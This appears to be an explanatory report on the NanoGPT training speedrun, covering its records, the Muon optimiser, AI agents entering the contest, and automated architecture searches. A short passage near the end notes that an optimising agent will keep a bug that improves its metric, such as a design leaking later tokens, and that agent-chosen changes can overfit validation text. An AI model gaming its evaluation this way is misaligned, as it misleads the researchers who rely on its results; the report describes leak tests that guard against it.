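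The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the model must reach a loss of 3.28 nats on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using eight H100 chips. Entrants can change almost anything except the text. Because the loss varies between runs, they must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

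The target comes from a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained in 45 minutes in May 2024. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to about 86 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported 77.5 seconds in June 2026, about 35 times as fast as Karpathy's run.

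| Records | Period | Time (minutes) | Speed-up | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | May–October 2024 | 45 to 15.2 | 3.0× | 31% |
| 6–10 | October–November 2024 | 15.2 to 7.8 | 1.9× | 14% |
| 11–15 | November–December 2024 | 7.8 to 3.95 | 2.0× | 15% |
| 16–20 | December 2024–January 2025 | 3.95 to 2.99 | 1.3× | 6% |
| 22–77 | February 2025–March 2026 | 3.00 to 1.43 | 2.1× | 1.3% |

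The average gain fell about 20-fold between the first row and the last. The power law that Erdil and Sevilla fitted to machine-learning benchmarks predicts about a sixfold fall. Part of the difference may come from entrants submitting smaller changes separately once they had found the large ones. If the time keeps falling with the number of records as it did between records 20 and 77, halving it again will take about 200 more records.

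Progress over time looks better than progress per record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. By the following June it had fallen by a factor of 2.3 in total, so the quiet first half of 2025 did not mean that the ideas had run out. But each improvement was small, and the same progress took many more of them.

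### Where the speed-up came from

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type of change. Records 2 to 10 gave a combined speed-up of 5.8×, which splits as follows when the gains within each type are multiplied together.

| Type of change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2.1× |
| Learning rate and position encoding | 1.4× |
| Optimiser | 1.4× |
| Parallelisation, software version and number format | 1.3× |

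*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, likewise finds that architecture contributed most over the whole contest. "Architecture" there means changes within a transformer, such as a different activation function or extra skip connections. Some records also mix categories. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30% by replacing dense attention over 1,024 tokens with windowed attention over a much longer sequence, a change that only became practical with a newly released software library.

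The rules fix the training text, so better data contributed nothing, but entrants found ways for the model to learn more from each token. By early 2025 it needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction, while training time had fallen 15-fold. Nearly all the speed-up therefore came from doing less arithmetic. The post estimates that everything else, such as using the chips more fully, contributed only about 1.1×. Karpathy's starting code already used FlashAttention and other optimisations, which left little room for further gains of that kind.

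The 31-fold speed-up to March 2026 overstates what entrants discovered, because the starting design was old. METR's researcher used Claude Code to classify all 77 records by the origin of the idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7× speed-up, techniques that entrants adapted gave 3.0×, and techniques they invented gave 1.6×. One invention, the Muon optimiser, cut the time by a factor of 1.26 when it first appeared, so the other inventions together gave about 1.3×. None of the first 21 records reached 1.5× by itself.

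### Looking for one more improvement

djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three Yale students tried to beat a record of 81.8 seconds in May 2026. They tested a couple of dozen ideas, many from recent papers, and one worked. It removes from each token's attention output the part that points in the same direction as the token's own value vector, since the residual connection already carries that information. Removing all of it didn't help enough. Letting each attention head learn how much to remove saved 30 of 1,440 training steps and about 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%.

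Confirming such a small gain took little compute, since the noise floor was about 0.0014 nats and ten 80-second runs on eight chips take less than two chip-hours. Few other problems in the field allow such a precise test with so little compute.

A speedrun entrant would have good reason to reject the following techniques, but those reasons may not apply to a run that lasts weeks, which the contest can't measure. Several newer optimisers keep slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the whole speedrun was shorter than that. A schedule that began with short sequences saved time on each step, but lost it because the software had to recompile whenever the length changed. Attention sinks, which mattered a lot in MiMo-V2-Flash, had no net effect because the start-of-text token already served the same purpose.

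djdumpling calls the recipe "a tight local optimum along nearly every direction we probed". A replacement for an existing part has to beat something that people have tuned for months, whereas an addition only has to be better than nothing. The largest late gains fit this pattern. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, added a table that looks up an extra vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens, which took 5.1 seconds off the record in January 2026, about 5% of the run. A recipe can therefore resist nearly every change to its existing parts and still improve when somebody adds a new one.

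### What carried over to larger models

Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a gain of 2.5×. At 124 million parameters, the recipes of that date were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. Most of the gain therefore remained at 12 times the size, and the apparent drop may only reflect the different measures used in the two tests. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to scale. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), credits the speedrun with many of the recent gains in nanochat, a separate codebase.

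The Muon optimizer has spread the furthest. It updates a whole weight matrix at once, whereas Adam sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix G, which can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds G's strength in each of a set of perpendicular directions. It then replaces G with roughly UVᵀ, which makes the strengths nearly equal so that a few directions can't dominate the update.

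Factoring G exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales it down and applies a polynomial five times. Each pass changes every strength σ to

3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵

Starting strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.71 and 0.70. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on the chips, and adds less than 2% to training time.

Jordan estimated that Muon made the speedrun about 1.5 times as data-efficient. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, the standard version of Adam, across five model sizes from 100 million to 4 billion parameters. That makes it 1.11 to 1.18 times as data-efficient, a smaller gain than Jordan estimated. The advantage held or grew with larger batches, which helps developers who want to spread training over more chips. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find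 Them* (2025) found that the speed-ups from newer optimisers shrink as models grow. If that trend continues, the gain in a frontier model could be very small.

A lower loss may not mean a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon-trained and AdamW-trained models after fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for particular tasks. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models performed better. Larger models reached this point at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters.

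The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, nevertheless chose Muon, which suggests they expected it to help at their scale. Muon came from small, inexpensive experiments and became widely used, which is rare for such ideas. But its measured gain is well short of a doubling, and it is a change to the optimiser rather than the architecture.

### AI agents on the speedrun

By April 2026 the speedrun's history credited four records to AI agents working with people. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate improvements, but similar to recent human ones. *Aster* (2026) puts three of the gains at 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The largest of these, from the Aster agent, came from code that moved data more efficiently and avoided repeated calculations. Another agent, Station, discovered that the compiled program had not applied one of its settings for months.

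Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much bigger effort on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. They reduced the number of steps to 2,930, which is 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

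The search used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or about 2×10²² operations if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. A 2% saving on a 10²⁴-operation training run would save only as much compute as the search used, and only if the whole gain carried over to that run. Both agents relied heavily on ideas from human entrants. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

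Later agents searched much better. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts at the same task without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in under nine days, while the best human claim was 2,600. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps and GPT-5.5 had reached 3,234.

The models mostly found the same ideas but differed in how they handled evidence. Weaker models rejected an idea after one noisy run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together.

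Even so, no run produced a fundamentally new method. The agreement between models is weak evidence that few good ideas remain, because the models were all trained on much the same literature.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, has an agent edit one file of training code to lower one number. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) describes its best-known session, in which the agent tried some 700 changes to a 12-layer version of nanochat over about two days and kept about 20. Applied together to a 24-layer model, these changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speedup of 1.12×, or about 0.6% per change.

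The larger model was an important check because useless changes can pass a single test by chance. If all 700 changes had been useless and the agent had kept any that beat a well-measured baseline by two standard deviations in a single run, it would still have kept about 16. The result on 24 layers shows that the 20 changes helped as a set, but not that each one did. adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session failed to appear in the next, and that hundreds of experiments scored against the same validation text could end up fitting that text.

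Most of the changes were also small adjustments. The Garry's List article *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* lists the changes kept in a session of 83 experiments. They include a smaller batch, a longer cooldown and several new learning rates. The architectural changes are shorter attention windows and one extra layer.

Others have reported larger gains. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran 37 experiments overnight on a company model and got a 19% improvement. Recursive reached the previous best loss on the autoresearch task 1.3 times faster. Lütke's model had probably been tuned far less than nanochat, and the autoresearch task has a very small compute budget, so neither result is strong evidence about large models.

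### Automated searches for linear attention

The speedrun agents mostly tuned a finished design, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, had agents design new kinds of layer. Their system, ASI-Arch, proposes a form of linear attention, writes the code, trains a model and analyses the result to choose the next proposal. It ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 designs that Xu and colleagues call state of the art. The best one beat DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does.

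That gain is small, at about one point. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a similar system with a similar result, puts Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet at 0.34 points, and the gain is three times that. Luck could explain much of it. If ASI-Arch's benchmark scores were as noisy as those of Zhao and colleagues, the best of 1,773 equally good designs would appear to lead by about 0.7 points.

The baselines were also easy to beat. DeltaNet and Mamba2 date from 2024 or earlier, and Gated DeltaNet had already improved on both. "State of the art" here means the best among linear-attention designs only. The references in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) list the paper under its original, less modest title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. A one-point gain over older designs can't support a comparison to the program that beat the world's best Go players.

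A later search, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), uses stronger human-designed baselines than DeltaNet, so beating them would mean more. They include GDN2, a 2026 successor to Gated DeltaNet, and the variant from Kimi Linear. Sixteen agents running on GPT-6 Astra start from GDN2 and share a budget of 80 rounds, using models of about 150 million parameters. The best design is then tested at 1.3 billion parameters.

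Both searches cover a narrow space. The 2026 agents can change how a layer stores, updates and reads its memory, but not the number of layers, their width or the feed-forward network. These limits make the comparison fair, since any gain must come from the new layer, but they also rule out a change as large as the one from recurrence to attention. The 2015 search for a better LSTM ruled out such a change too. *ASI-Evolve* starts its search with about 150 notes from 100 papers on efficient sequence models. The notes save the agents from rediscovering known ideas, but probably also keep them close to those ideas.

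Automated search also needs protection against false successes. A design that accidentally gives the model access to later tokens will predict the next token extremely well but be useless for writing text. *ASI-Evolve* tests each design for such leaks, because an agent optimizing a metric will keep a bug that improves it.

### Faster code is not better architecture

Some of the largest gains reported for AI agents come from making existing code run faster. METR mentions that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves programs by repeatedly mutating and testing them, sped up GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. Anthropic's reported 52-fold speed-up on a training-code task in June 2026 is another example.

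Such results depend heavily on how slow the code was to begin with. The speedrun agents, which started from code that experts had already optimised, gained 1% or 2% at a time. Nobody could make a well-optimised training run 52 times faster in the same way, because its chips already run at a third or more of their peak speed. The gains from a better architecture have no such obvious limit.

Faster code can still help new architectures indirectly. A new layer, such as linear attention, can lose to the transformer partly because it lacks good kernels. If agents can write those kernels cheaply, more designs will get a fair test.

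### What cheaper search changes

Agents have made it easy to try an idea in a small model. One speedrun run took about 5×10¹⁷ operations in early 2025, while the full controlled test described earlier takes about 5×10²¹, or 10,000 times as many.

If the expected best of n designs rises slowly with n, as it does under the earlier assumptions, running more small trials won't help much on its own. Progress then depends on how many candidates a company can afford to confirm with full tests. Doubling the efficiency of a 10²⁴-operation run would save enough compute for about 100 of these tests.

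A hundred full-scale tests are plenty if small runs can identify the promising designs, but not if the gains appear only at large scale. If one design in 1,000 would double efficiency in a large model but looked ordinary in every small test, 100 full-scale tests chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of including it. Companies can combine many changes in one test, as Karpathy did with his 20, but a bad change can then cancel out a good one.

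Agents may help most with the testing that researchers tend to skimp on. They could run hundreds of tuning trials for each new design at several small sizes, enough to estimate whether its advantage grows with size. The agents of early 2026 weren't careful enough for this. Prime Intellect saw them test a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, then drop it. It suspected that some of the rejected ideas were good. The stronger models in its later experiment made fewer of these mistakes.
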